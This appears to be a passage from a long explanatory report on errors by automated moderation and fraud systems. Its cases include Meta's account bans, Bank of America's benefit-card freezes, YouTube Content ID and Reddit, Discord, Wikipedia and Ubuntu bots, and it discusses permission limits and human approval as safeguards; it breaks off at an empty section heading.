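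More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. Infobae reports that Meta had accused many of the signatories of sharing child exploitation material.

Such complaints show that wrongful bans happen and that some victims cannot get them reversed through the ordinary channels, but not how often Meta gets a ban wrong. Even if all 750 comments came from innocent people, they would make up 7.5% of 10,000 bans but less than 0.1% of a million. The commenters are also not a random sample, since guilty users have reason to claim innocence and many innocent ones will never have heard of the Oversight Board. The newspaper cases are better evidence that particular bans were wrong, but reporters look for such cases.

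The Board wants platforms to publish figures that would show the total number of bans and how many followed a single violation. To estimate an error rate, independent reviewers would also have to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. They would need to distinguish errors in classifying a post from errors in deciding who was responsible for it. If the hackers who seized Rodney's accounts posted the material, the detector classified the post correctly but Meta blamed the wrong person, so a more accurate detector would not have helped her.

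### False flags that skip the steps

For the most serious categories, a user's protection depends almost entirely on the accuracy of one finding. In the opening example, requiring five strikes reduced wrongful bans from millions to about eight. But if one in 1,000 of the roughly 10 million false strikes a year fell into a category that brings an immediate ban, about 10,000 innocent people would lose their accounts each year. Adding more steps to the ordinary strike process would not protect any of them.

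The Board noticed that many complaints about unexplained bans and instant rejections seemed to concern violations of this kind, though it called the evidence anecdotal. A platform cannot simply apply its ordinary series of penalties to child abuse material, since nobody should get ten chances to post it. But it can block further posts at once and delay the ban until a person has checked the finding.

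Software that reacts to an account's activity can also act outside the strike system. In October 2026, on a weekend of planned nationwide protests, Meta's systems deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a movement that opposes President Trump. Meta restored the account and apologised. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed systems that had reacted to very frequent posts, shares or comments. In a statement quoted in The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), he said the spike in activity was mainly in the account's "reading" behaviour. A program that copies pages in bulk would produce such a spike, but Stone did not say what the system had mistaken the account for.

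The Board said that Meta should have included the account in cross-check, its programme of extra review for selected accounts, and that this would probably have prevented the error. This would not help a smaller group with the same spike in activity. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta also blamed errors in its systems that autumn for restrictions on the Brazilian president's campaign and on a Florida Senate candidate.

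### False strikes with a common cause

Errors also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. A classifier that mistakes body art for self-harm, as Bluesky's sometimes does, will rarely cause problems for most users, but it may flag a tattoo artist every week.

Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million innocent users each post ten pictures a year of a kind that the detector misreads half the time. Each has about a 62% chance of getting five false strikes within the year, so about 6,200 of them would lose their accounts, compared with eight of all 100 million when the mistakes were random. But they would receive only about 50,000 false strikes, or 0.5% of the total, so the problem would hardly show in the platform's average error rate.

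Meta's rule on removing several posts at once helps if the software flags a whole album in one pass, but not if it flags one picture a week. A better safeguard would treat strikes with the same apparent cause as one finding until a person has reviewed them. The platform would need to record which detector and which rule produced each strike, and outsiders cannot tell whether Meta keeps such records.

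Small penalties can make the problem worse, because people seldom contest them. Meta says it removes a strike when it finds that the post followed the rules. But an innocent user who ignores a warning keeps the strike for a year, and may have six earlier strikes by the time a penalty is serious enough to appeal. The training course clears only a first strike, and it requires someone who did nothing wrong to take a lesson on the rules.

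### Abusers who stay below the threshold

The features that protect innocent users also give real offenders more time. On Facebook's published scale, someone who receives a strike every six weeks never has more than nine at once, because the oldest expires before the tenth arrives. They can therefore avoid ever being blocked from posting for more than a week. Undetected violations give offenders even more time because they don't lead to strikes. If a platform catches one violation in five, close to the rate researchers measured at Bluesky, an abuser will publish about 50 violating posts on average before receiving ten strikes.

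In the Oversight Board's case, weak penalties combined with slow detection. The account's owner kept posting through ten restrictions that did not affect his posts, and Meta overlooked two death threats until the victim found a way to reach its staff. The Board argued that the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, because earlier action on his violations would have given him more opportunities to understand the rules and change his behaviour.

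Lowering the threshold for bans would remove such people sooner, but it would also remove more users like the tattoo artist. A timed suspension eases this conflict. With the illustrative harm values used earlier, an operator that is 95% sure of a violation gains nothing on average from a permanent ban, 3.75 units from removing the post alone, and 4.25 units from a week's suspension. This small advantage disappears when the timing of a suspension matters more than its length. For No Kings, losing an account for even a day of that protest weekend was far worse than losing it for a week in a quiet month.

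## Control over users' money

The timing of a penalty matters even more when the penalty blocks someone's money. A person who gets back the full $1,000 after a month may still have been unable to pay rent that was due in the second week.

### Four powers and the cost of waiting

A company that handles users' money can act against them in four ways.

| Power | What happens to the user | What an innocent user has still lost after the company reverses it |
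|---|---|---|
| Stopping future earnings | Sales or advertising income ends, but the user keeps what they have already earned | Income that never existed, so nobody can release it |
| Delaying a payout | Money that the company owes arrives late | The costs of the delay |
| Freezing a balance | The user cannot spend money they already had, and may be unable to receive more | The costs of the delay, often including unpaid bills |
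| Taking money | The company keeps the money or pays it to someone else | The costs of the delay, and the money itself unless the company repays it |

The costs of a delay tend to rise in jumps. Suppose a bank freezes an unemployed tenant's card, which holds $2,000. For the first week the tenant borrows from friends, which costs perhaps $10 a day. Then the rent and a car payment bounce, and the cost rises to $100 a day. Under the earlier rule for action thresholds, these illustrative figures mean that if there is a 50% chance the money is stolen, the freeze does more good than harm on average only if someone reviews the case within about 26 days. If the chance is 20%, the limit is about 11 days.

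An account freeze might never cost a tenant with savings in a second account more than $10 a day. At a 20% chance of theft, the bank could then spend 50 days on its review. Banks often cannot see a customer's other accounts, but a bank that issues cards for unemployment benefits knows that the cardholders are out of work.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment benefits on prepaid cards. When a cardholder reports a payment they did not make, US law requires the bank to investigate, normally within ten business days. At first, investigators could compare the payment's location with where the customer lived, look at cash machine footage, or contact the customer. Reports of theft surged over the summer, and on 28 September the bank replaced these steps with an automated filter.

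The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes the filter. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The filter checked each theft report against three indicators, which the CFPB does not name. If a report met any one of them, the bank concluded without further investigation that no theft had occurred, and it froze the card. A customer who reported a $500 theft could therefore lose the $500 and, because of the report, access to any remaining money.

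A freeze also blocked new benefit payments to the card, which cut off the customer's income as well as their balance. People went weeks, and in some cases months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their cars.

Bank of America had reason to expect mistakes, because it had acknowledged in an internal presentation that September that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of individual accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The filter then wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports nationwide. The CFPB's order does not give the number of correct rejections, so readers cannot calculate the filter's precision from it.

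A fault stopped the freezes from taking effect for about two months that autumn. The bank discovered this and froze the flagged accounts on or about 17 December, except where a customer had asked it to reconsider or it had already reversed its finding. Because flagged cards kept working, data from those two months could have shown how much fraud the freezes prevented, but the order contains no such figure.

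#### How customers were kept from getting their money back

The worst obstacles the CFPB describes were in California. The bank's letters rejecting theft reports did not mention that it had also frozen the card. From December 2020, it sent a second letter several days after the freeze, but some customers never got one. Customers who called waited on hold for hours, and some were wrongly told that the state had ordered the freeze.

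Californians whose cards the bank froze generally had to prove their identity again to the state's benefits agency to regain access. The bank had not told the agency that it was about to start freezing cards. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it was answering and resolving 1% of calls. The bank almost certainly knew this, because it had met with the agency dozens of times that summer.

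Until March 2021 the bank made an exception only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Access to someone influential also helped Meta's banned users.

On 18 March 2021 the bank began to block flagged cards instead of freezing them. A blocked card could not make payments either, but its owner could get the block lifted by verifying their identity directly with the bank. This change reduced the harm of each mistake without altering the detector, and the bank could have made it on the first day. The bank kept using the same filter to reject reports until 8 June.

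The bank also used the filter to take back money it had already paid. In late September or early October 2020, it ran the filter on old reports from Californians that it had already investigated and paid. It reversed more than 11,000 of these payments, although it had told the customers that the credits were permanent. Until at least December 2021, it corrected a reversal only if the customer asked. The CFPB called this practice abusive and the freezes unfair. Under the law it applied, a practice can be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect themselves, and a customer could hardly defend a payment in a case the bank had closed.

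#### Penalties, redress and what has happened since

In July 2022 the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million. The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million (OCC, 2022). The OCC's order also required a committee to oversee the card programme, according to regreport.info's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022).

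The CFPB's case page, *Bank of America, N.A*, puts the direct and consequential harm to customers at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $200 million would come to more than $1,000 for each report the bank wrongly rejected. The bank had to repay the wrongly rejected claims and pay a lump sum for harm caused by the loss of access. Anyone who had lost more could submit evidence to an independent administrator, which matters because a lump sum covers a late fee much better than it covers an eviction. Customers whom the state found ineligible for benefits did not qualify for redress.

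The CFPB also banned the bank from rejecting a theft report or freezing a benefits card based solely on the result of an automated filter. The bank had to let Californians verify their identity with it directly, including in person at a branch.

The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). This does not prove that the bank complied with the whole order, because the OCC (2026) says it also ends orders when the remaining parts have become outdated or when it moves them into a new order.

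The CFPB's order runs until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it early, as it did with an order against U.S. Bank that also concerned unemployment cards. It terminated that order in September 2025, less than two years after issuing it (CFPB, 2025). The case page for the current order listed no termination in June 2026, so the ban on freezes based only on a filter appears to remain in force, though it applies only to this bank's unemployment cards.

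Bank of America's freezes cut people off from one source of income, but Michigan's benefits system, MiDAS, could take money that had never been in a benefits account, including wages from a claimant's next job. From 2013 to 2015 it automatically accused unemployed people of fraud, and it could count a claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire against them. The state then demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, and collected by seizing wages and tax refunds. A state review of about 22,000 of these findings concluded that 93% were wrong, as the federal appeals court recounted in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages from the state, which agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

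### How Content ID holds disputed revenue

YouTube's Content ID also has to act on far more cases than people could investigate, but it puts much less of a user's money at risk. The software compares videos with reference recordings supplied by copyright owners and automatically makes a claim against any video that matches. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that the owner chooses in advance whether to block the video, collect its advertising revenue, or only track its viewing figures.

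A claim usually affects only one video, not the rest of the channel. It is not a copyright strike, which YouTube records only after a valid legal request to remove a video. An incorrect match therefore cannot by itself count towards the loss of the channel, however often the software repeats it.

If both sides want the video to earn money, YouTube keeps running ads during a dispute and holds the revenue separately. It pays the money to whichever side wins, according to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*. YouTube introduced this arrangement because a video may get many of its views in its first few days, when a wrong claim would otherwise cost its maker the most. YouTube called the old situation frustrating for creators when it announced the change.

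The protection depends on how quickly the uploader reacts. Suppose the software makes a claim on 1 June. If the uploader disputes it within five days, YouTube holds everything the video has earned since 1 June. If the uploader waits until 11 June, YouTube holds only what the video earns from that date, and the claimant gets the first ten days' revenue. A creator who is travelling or ill in the week of a video's release can lose most of what it will ever earn. The hold doesn't help an uploader whose video the claimant has blocked, since a blocked video earns nothing. Blocking is less common, as rightsholders chose to collect revenue for over 90% of claims in 2025.

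The claimant, not YouTube, reviews the dispute, because YouTube does not know who has licensed what. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* sets out the steps:

- The claimant has 30 days to respond. If it does not, the claim expires.
- If the claimant rejects the dispute, the uploader may be able to appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to respond.
- To keep its claim after an appeal, the claimant has to file a formal removal request. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a strike.
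- The uploader can contest the removal with a counter notification, after which the claimant has to sue to keep the video down.

The deadlines prevent a claimant from tying up the money indefinitely by not responding. But the claimant judges its own case in the first two rounds, and an uploader who continues risks a strike over what began as a dispute about advertising revenue. The claimant can also file a removal request at any point in the dispute, so the uploader can be sure the penalty will stay mild only by accepting it.

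### What a dispute rate of 0.51% proves

YouTube reported 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in its transparency report for 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Of those who challenged a rejection, 75% won. 10,698 claims reached the stage at which the rightsholder would have to sue, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

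According to the figures, claimants gave up about 8.7 million claims after a dispute, or roughly 0.35% of all claims. Some of those claims may have been correct. An earlier edition of YouTube's *Transparency Report*, covering the second half of 2023, counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant either releases the claim or fails to respond in time. A record company, for example, might not bother to defend a valid claim on a video with 40 views.

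The low dispute rate is weak evidence that the 2.49 billion undisputed claims were correct. If 1% of them were wrong, that would add about 25 million errors, nearly three times the number of claims that uploaders defeated. Most undisputed claims may well be correct, since many people upload other people's music and are content to let its owner take the advertising revenue. But uploaders may also not dispute a wrong claim because the video earns little or because a dispute could lead to a strike. *We Learn Through Mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) reports interviews with creators about copyright moderation. Most of them censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting, which the paper links to fear of penalties and an inability to use appeals.

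People also seem more willing to object when they have more to lose. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. A removal takes the whole video down and brings a strike. The web form also attracts more abuse, and YouTube judged over 6% of requests made through it to be likely false claims of ownership, so uploaders probably contest these removals more often partly because more of the requests are invalid.

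Testing Content ID with recordings whose copyright status is already known gives better evidence than counting complaints. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this in *Out of Tune* by privately uploading several thousand videos, and they describe the technology behind Content ID as advanced. Even perfect matching would not make every claim valid, because the software can correctly recognise a recording that the claimant does not own or that the uploader has paid to use.

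### Payout holds and account closures

Payment companies hold money partly because a sale can go wrong well after the buyer has paid. PayPal's terms for US customers have long allowed it to hold a payment to a seller for up to 21 days, and to hold the balance of a customer who has broken its rules for up to 180 days. Buyers generally have 180 days to open a dispute, so the longer hold keeps money available for refunds.

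Both holds have an end date, but the longer one requires much more confidence that the seller is committing fraud. Suppose a hold on $2,000 costs an innocent seller as much as the freeze cost the tenant in the earlier example. After 21 days the seller has lost $1,470, and the hold is justified if the chance of fraud is above about 42%. After 180 days the loss is $17,370, and the chance of fraud has to be above about 90%. A company that begins a long hold on the same evidence as a short one is therefore making a mistake, unless it plans to review the case during the hold. It could also release the money in stages as the risk of refunds falls, since most buyers who never received their goods will have complained well before the sixth month.

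The United Kingdom has limited how quickly a company can close a payment account. Under the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Terminations) (Amendment) Regulations 2025, a provider ending an open-ended contract must generally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a specific explanation. The rules apply to contracts made from 28 April 2026, so many existing customers will not benefit. The exceptions mainly concern crime. For example, a provider can act sooner where money-laundering law requires it, and does not have to give reasons that the law forbids it to disclose.

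Ninety days is enough time for most people to open another account and redirect their wages and bills. However, a notice period protects customers only while the account still works. If the bank freezes the balance on the first day, they cannot use their money during those 90 days. Exceptions to the notice period are hard to avoid, because without them a money launderer could use the account for another three months. But a customer whom the software wrongly flags for financial crime may also lose the protection just when they need it, much as a false finding in Meta's most serious categories bypasses the strike system.

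### Limits on financial powers and the fraud they let through

A company can hold disputed money until it knows who should have it, as happens under Content ID. Bank of America could have done the same with the 11,000 payments it reversed, by holding an equal amount on each card while someone looked at the case again. This would still have hurt customers who needed the money, but those who turned out to be right would only have had to wait for its release. The bank would have lost any credit a fraudster had already spent, but a reversal would not have recovered much of that either, so the additional loss from holding first is probably small.

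If a hold on a user's money expires unless the company finds evidence of fraud, the company bears the cost of a slow review. Suppose a bank freezes 1,000 accounts with $2,000 in each, and 300 of them are fraudulent. If it has reviewed 600 at random by the deadline, it has to release the other 400, about 120 of which are fraudulent, and it loses about $240,000. It can reduce that loss by reviewing the most suspicious accounts first or by hiring more reviewers. Without a deadline, the roughly 280 innocent customers among the 400 would have to wait for their money until the bank reviewed their accounts.

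**Partial access for living costs.** The same bank could let each customer withdraw $300 a week during the review. The 300 fraudsters would take up to $90,000 a week, and the 700 innocent customers could buy food and pay at least some of their rent. Organised criminals might open hundreds of accounts to collect the allowance on each, so the bank would need to check identities before paying it. The CFPB did not require anything like this from Bank of America, and there is no evidence from these cases on how much fraud it would attract. A simpler measure would be to send new income by another route. California could already mail benefit cheques, so freezing a card need not have stopped the next payment, although a cheque sent to a fraudster's address would have been lost.

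Bank of America made the release of frozen accounts depend on an agency that was resolving one call in a hundred. A company that freezes accounts should be able to unfreeze them itself, and should have enough staff to keep up. If it freezes 1,000 innocent customers a day and each release takes half an hour, it needs about 63 people working eight-hour days. With 20 people it can release 320 customers a day, and the queue grows by 680. Staff will also release some accounts to impostors, particularly where a criminal has stolen the documents needed to pass an identity check. Requiring branch visits makes this harder, but it excludes people who live far from a branch or cannot travel, so the bank still needs a staffed telephone line.

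## Permissions that rule out severe actions

The CFPB's order forbids Bank of America from freezing a benefits card solely because a filter has flagged it. A rule like this protects customers only while the bank obeys it and its engineers make no mistakes. An operator can give a firmer guarantee by building the system so that the program has no way to freeze the card.

To act on an account, a program sends the platform's servers a request with a credential, a secret code that identifies the program. The servers check which actions that credential allows. If it doesn't allow closing accounts, they reject any request to close one, whether the request resulted from a wrong score, a bug or an instruction hidden in a post. This protection depends on the servers checking correctly. It also blocks only the actions that the operator has not permitted, so a program that may remove posts can still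 remove every post on the service.

### The parts of a permission limit

Discord consists of separate communities, and a community's owner can add bots, which are programs with their own accounts. The owner gives each bot one or more roles, and each role carries a set of permissions. "Manage Messages", "Kick Members" and "Ban Members" are separate permissions, so a bot can delete messages without being able to ban anyone.

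Discord checks these permissions whenever a bot tries to act, and the bot's code cannot override the check. A bot that lacks the permission it needs gets a "Missing Permissions" error, according to *Permissions extended*, a discord.js guide for bot developers.

Roles also have a ranking. According to Discord, a bot can kick or ban only members whose highest role is below its own. It also cannot grant a permission it does not hold, so a bot without the power to ban cannot create a role that has it. The ranking protects few people by default. In a community of 10,000 where only 12 moderators rank above the bot, a bot with the ban permission can still ban almost everyone else. The owner could easily extend the protection by giving long-standing members a role that ranks above the bot but carries no extra permissions.

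A platform can also keep the power to ban in a separate service with its own credential and rules about which requests to accept. The detector then needs permission only to send a flag. Bluesky's system is similarly divided. Singh and colleagues explain that its labeler publishes labels and another component, the App View, applies them to what users see. Anyone can run a labeler, but an outsider's labels affect only the users who subscribe to that labeler.

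### Moderation bots on Discord, Reddit and Wikipedia

Four widely used tools work without the power to ban.

| Tool | What it can do | What it cannot do | Who can widen its powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord's AutoMod | Block a message, alert moderators, suspend a member for a set time | Kick or ban a member | People with the "Manage Server" or "Administrator" permission choose among its actions; only Discord can add new ones |
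| Reddit's AutoModerator | Report, remove or approve posts and comments | Ban a user | The community's moderators write its rules; only Reddit can add new actions |
| Wikipedia's ClueBot NG | Undo an edit and warn the editor | Block an account or delete a page | Its operators, with approval from Wikipedia's volunteers |
| Wikimedia's Automoderator | Undo edits that score above a threshold | Block an account, or undo an administrator's edit | Local administrators set the threshold; its developers control the rest |

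AutoMod's most serious action is the suspension, which Discord calls a timeout. A member in timeout can only see channels and read old messages, which is close to the read-only mode that the Oversight Board suggested for Instagram. Discord's *Auto Moderation* allows timeouts only for rules about keywords and excessive mentions, and setting one up requires an additional permission.

Discord says AutoMod also cannot time out members for using words on Discord's ready-made lists of offensive words. This restriction is sensible because Discord keeps those lists secret, so a community's moderators cannot check them for words that might catch innocent members. AutoMod works only inside one community, unlike Discord's own system, which mistakenly banned users over pictures of grids.

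Reddit's moderators control what AutoModerator does, which *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes as the tool's key advantage. Android Authority reports that a newer tool, Rules Hub, uses large language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule. Moderators write the rules, can test them on old posts, and choose whether the tool queues, filters or removes what it finds.

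#### Wikipedia's approval process

On English Wikipedia, a bot's operators must ask for approval before it can edit freely, and again for a substantially new task. Approval usually includes a trial in which other editors inspect the bot's work. During ClueBot NG's trial, someone asked why it had classified an edit as vandalism, and a developer replied that it had probably failed to recognise HTML colour codes. Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) also records a complaint from an editor who found the bot's warning harsh. The editor had not realised that users could undo the bot's action, and worried that trying again would make the bot treat them as more of a vandal. Users who do not know that a penalty is reversible may leave.

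Automoderator, a newer tool from the Wikimedia Foundation, estimates how likely an edit is to be reverted, and undoes it if the likelihood is high enough. It never reverts edits by administrators or other bots, new pages, or people undoing their own edits, according to MediaWiki's *Moderator Tools/Automoderator*. It also never reverts someone who has undone one of its actions, so an innocent editor can restore their work without waiting for an appeal. A vandal can also restore their edit, which volunteers then have to deal with.

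Administrators on each wiki set the threshold. In a conversation published on archive.tw, Chris Albon recalled that Turkish Wikipedia's was about 0.985. If the scores are calibrated, the earlier formula implies that a wrongly undone edit is about 66 times as bad as an act of vandalism left in place. Volunteers would remove most of the vandalism anyway, which helps justify a threshold that seems strict for such a mild action. reframe[Tech] cites a study by Geiger and Halfaker which found that when ClueBot NG was down, editors still removed obvious vandalism but took twice as long. The bot therefore mainly saves time, and Wikipedia can leave doubtful edits to people.

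Administrators can lower the threshold without giving Automoderator any new permission. For this reason, the design notes on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, say that editors who patrol for vandalism should be able to see every change to its settings. In April 2026 developers were also working on a log-only mode, which would let a community see which edits the tool would have reverted before allowing it to revert any (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026).

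### Ubuntu's administrator bot

Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, runs its community chat on Matrix, a network of independently operated servers whose users can talk to one another. Its moderation bot has administrator rights in every publicly listed room. Ubuntu's *Moderator bot* gives three reasons:

- A malicious user who tries to take over a room cannot throw the bot out.
- Ubuntu's operators can regain control of a room if all its administrators leave or lose their accounts. Because Matrix has no central authority over rooms, even the person running the server might otherwise be unable to do this.
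- The bot can change sensitive settings, such as the default powers of people in the room.

These are good reasons to have an administrator account that the operators can always reach, but weaker reasons to give administrator rights to the program that handles everyday bans. Ubuntu could keep one administrator account for emergencies, with its credential stored offline, and run the daily bot from another account that can ban people but cannot change who controls the room. If an attacker removed the daily bot, an operator could use the emergency account to restore it. Until then, the room would have no automated protection, which could matter during a spam attack at night. The operators would also have two accounts per room to maintain.

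Splitting the accounts would not solve the problem of imported bans. The bot subscribes to ban lists from other servers that Ubuntu trusts, and it automatically bans anyone on them from Ubuntu's server. Other servers can subscribe to Ubuntu's list too. Sharing bans can stop a known spammer before they post anything, and new accounts are so easy to create that operators who waited for each one to misbehave would never catch up.

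However, each subscription also brings in the other server's mistakes. Suppose a server subscribes to ten lists, and each includes one in 2,000 innocent users, independently of the others. About one innocent user in 200 would be banned, ten times as many as with a single list, even if the server's own operators never made a mistake.

A wrong ban can also spread beyond the servers that subscribe directly. If five servers copy it, one mistake becomes six bans. If each of the five also republishes the bans it imports, and has five subscribers of its own, the total rises to 31, and after one more round to 156. Ubuntu does not say whether its list includes imported bans. If it does not, the bans Ubuntu imports go no further than its own server.

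Republishing would make mistakes harder to correct as well. Two servers that subscribe to each other could each keep a ban because it is still on the other's list, even after the server that made the mistake has lifted it. An operator may also take the same name on six lists as strong evidence, even though five of the entries are copies. If lists recorded where each ban originated, the bot could count independent findings. It could then ban automatically when two servers had each caught the account spamming, and refer other cases to an operator.

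### How often people reverse low-power bots

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,272,178 approvals and removals made over five years, ending in November 2022, in 24 Reddit communities that had chosen to publish their moderation logs. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took conflicting actions on the same post or comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of all the actions. Of the disputed sequences, 87% began with a bot's action and ended with a human's. In 93% of those, a person approved the post or comment immediately after a bot had removed it.

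Many removals came from crude word filters. One filter, meant to catch discussion of transgender topics, searched for "tren" and removed a comment containing "entrenched". Another removed a comment in which someone jokingly called themselves a "europoor". A moderator could restore either comment with a single action.

The 87% is hard to reconcile with the study's figure of 54% for disputed actions that belonged to cases with no bot. At most 8% of the sequences could have involved only humans, so for both figures to hold, each of those cases would need about 28 approvals and removals on average. That is implausible, so the two figures probably describe different sets of cases. The study is better evidence that people often correct bots than it is of the exact share of disputes that bots start.

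Bots took about 1.9 million of the actions, and at most about 133,000 disputed cases involved a bot, or seven for every 100 bot actions, so the 87% does not mean that bots are wrong 87% of the time. Some of those reversals were probably routine, since moderators can have a bot hold a comment until someone reviews it. But an undisputed removal may also be wrong. Filters for words like "idiot" in political communities removed a comment whose author was describing their own scrolling habits, and moderators there rarely reversed such removals.

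The communities in the study are mostly political or controversial. The researchers identified bots by words such as "auto" or "bot" in their usernames and treated the last action as the correct one. Because they left out bans, their data cannot show how moderators would have handled the same mistakes by a more powerful bot.

Restricting a bot to mild actions leaves people with a lot of work. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) points out that moderators often have to review what AutoModerator removes or flags and answer complaints about it. After interviewing 16 Reddit moderators, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues concluded in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019) that moderators needed better tools for checking how their rules performed. A log of how often people reversed each rule's actions would quickly expose a rule like "tren".

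#### Reversed labels on Bluesky

Singh and colleagues found 206,724 labels that Bluesky had applied to posts and later withdrawn. These made up between 1% and 2% of its post labels for 2025, depending on whether the total includes posts that the researchers could not retrieve. The time between a post's creation and the withdrawal of its label varied widely.

| Label | Median time from posting to withdrawal |
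|---|---|
| Self-harm | 21 hours |
| Graphic media | 1.5 days |
| Sexual | 3.4 days |
| Rude, intolerant | 12 to 15 days |
| Spam, general warning | 44 to 47 days |

These times include the period before Bluesky applied the label and any time the user took to notice and complain. People apply the "rude" label a median of 8.4 days after posting, so much of its delay probably came before the label. The "spam" label usually arrives within two seconds, so nearly all of its delay came afterwards. By default, Bluesky hides posts labelled as spam, so a typical post in that group was hidden from most readers for about six weeks. A label is a mild penalty if Bluesky withdraws it the next day, but a more severe one if it lasts six weeks, because few people will read the post by then.

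The log does not record why Bluesky withdrew a label. Singh and colleagues suggest that many of the withdrawn labels came from software errors, which were then reported by the people whose posts were labeled. If about 5% of labels are wrong, as the weighted precision suggests, there are two and a half to four times as many wrong labels as withdrawn ones. This rough estimate suggests that most mistaken labels stay in place.

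### How the limits erode

A Discord bot with several roles gets every permission that any of them grants, so adding a role can increase the bot's powers across the community but never reduce them. An owner who adds a role for a temporary task has to remember to remove it.

Advice on fixing errors can also lead owners to grant a bot more power than it needs. MEE6, a company that makes a popular Discord bot, has a help page called *Role Too Low in Hierarchy* for owners whose bot cannot manage a member's role or ban someone who ranks above it. The page tells them to check that the bot has either "Manage Roles" or "Administrator", and to move its role higher in the list. This fixes the error, but "Administrator" includes the power to ban, and a higher role lets the bot act on more members. A bot that only hands out roles needs just "Manage Roles" and a role high enough for that task.

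Sometimes the platform offers no narrow permission. Anyone who edits AutoMod's rules on Discord needs "Manage Server", which also covers much of a community's basic structure. In *[Suggestion] Role Permissions*, a thread on Discord's support forum, a user describes an owner who is reluctant to grant it, although everyone agrees that the moderators should be able to update the filters. Discord requires the same permission to list the rules, so a program that only checks them for mistakes must also be able to rewrite them. A separate read-only permission would fix this.

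#### Flags that trigger bans

A limit can also fail without any change to the program's permissions, if another program acts on its findings. AutoMod cannot ban anyone, but a community can use Technified, a third-party bot, to add a ban to the actions that follow a match in AutoMod's word filter. Discord's example of a broad filter is a search for "ana" anywhere in a word, which also matches "bananas". AutoMod alone would at worst put the author of a matching message in timeout, but with Technified's added action the author could be banned.

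Bluesky's labeler can have similarly serious effects. In 2025 it applied just over two million takedown labels to accounts. Publishing a label is the same operation whether the label is "nudity" or "takedown", so the labeler's power depends on how the App View responds. To limit the labeler, the operator has to restrict which labels it may issue or have the App View refuse takedown labels that come directly from a classifier. Meta's strikes raise the same problem, because they let a detector that can only remove posts contribute to closing accounts.

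Even a tool that can only remove comments can shut someone out. Alipour and colleagues found removals based on account age or low karma, Reddit's measure of how other users rate someone's contributions. A newcomer whose comments are all removed is effectively banned until they meet the requirement, and it is hard to raise low karma when nobody can see what they write.

An operator can test for these routes by creating a dummy account and having the detector flag it as many times as possible for every violation it recognises, without human intervention. If the account ends up closed, the detector can ban accounts even if its permissions don't include banning. The operator should repeat the test whenever someone adds a role, a rule or another program that reads the flags.

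## Human approval before severe actions

A program without permission to close accounts can still propose a closure to a person who has it. That person decides before anything happens to the user, whereas an appeal starts after the user has lost the account. Some laws require a human decision for certain actions, but an operator can also add an approval step voluntarily.

### What the reviewer sees and decides

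Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer from New Zealand, lost his Facebook account in May 2026 under a rule against exploiting people for profit. He suspects the cause was his post earlier that day seeking a paid babysitter, according to FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026). He could no longer pause his advertisements, and by late October Meta had charged him $1,319 for them.

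A reviewer deciding a case like McDowall's needs to see the whole post and its replies, as well as the phrase that triggered the software. The review screen should show which kind of detector raised the flag, because a match with a catalogued image needs a different check from a classifier's prediction about a new image. It should also show the account's history and what the user would lose, which for McDowall included control over advertisements he was paying for.

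The reviewer should be able to approve the ban, choose a milder penalty, reject the proposal, or pass the case to someone who knows the language or the subject. If the only choices are to ban the account or do nothing, a reviewer who thinks only the post should be removed has to be either too harsh or too lenient.

The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a proposed ban. Suppose the software proposes 2,000 bans a day, 95% of them correct, and the staff can review only 1,500. If unreviewed bans take effect after a day, the service closes 500 accounts without review, 25 of which belong to innocent people. If unreviewed bans lapse, those 25 people keep their accounts, but so do 475 violators. Hiding the flagged posts in the meantime limits the harm those violators do.

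An approval protects users only if the software cannot act without it. The service that closes accounts should therefore refuse any ban that lacks a recorded approval. The record should list the account, the action, the evidence and the reviewer, and it should expire. The service can then reject an approval that was for a different account or a milder penalty, or one that another program has already used. Only the review tool should be able to create these records. If the detector could also create them, a bug in it could produce both a ban and its approval.

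Fake accounts are difficult for this design because spammers can register thousands in an hour, and no staff could approve each closure. An operator could reasonably exempt accounts from approval if they are a few hours old and have no messages, contacts or money, because an innocent owner would lose little. The exemption should depend on what the account contains, which the action service can check, and not on the detector's finding that it is fake.

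### How many reviewers it takes

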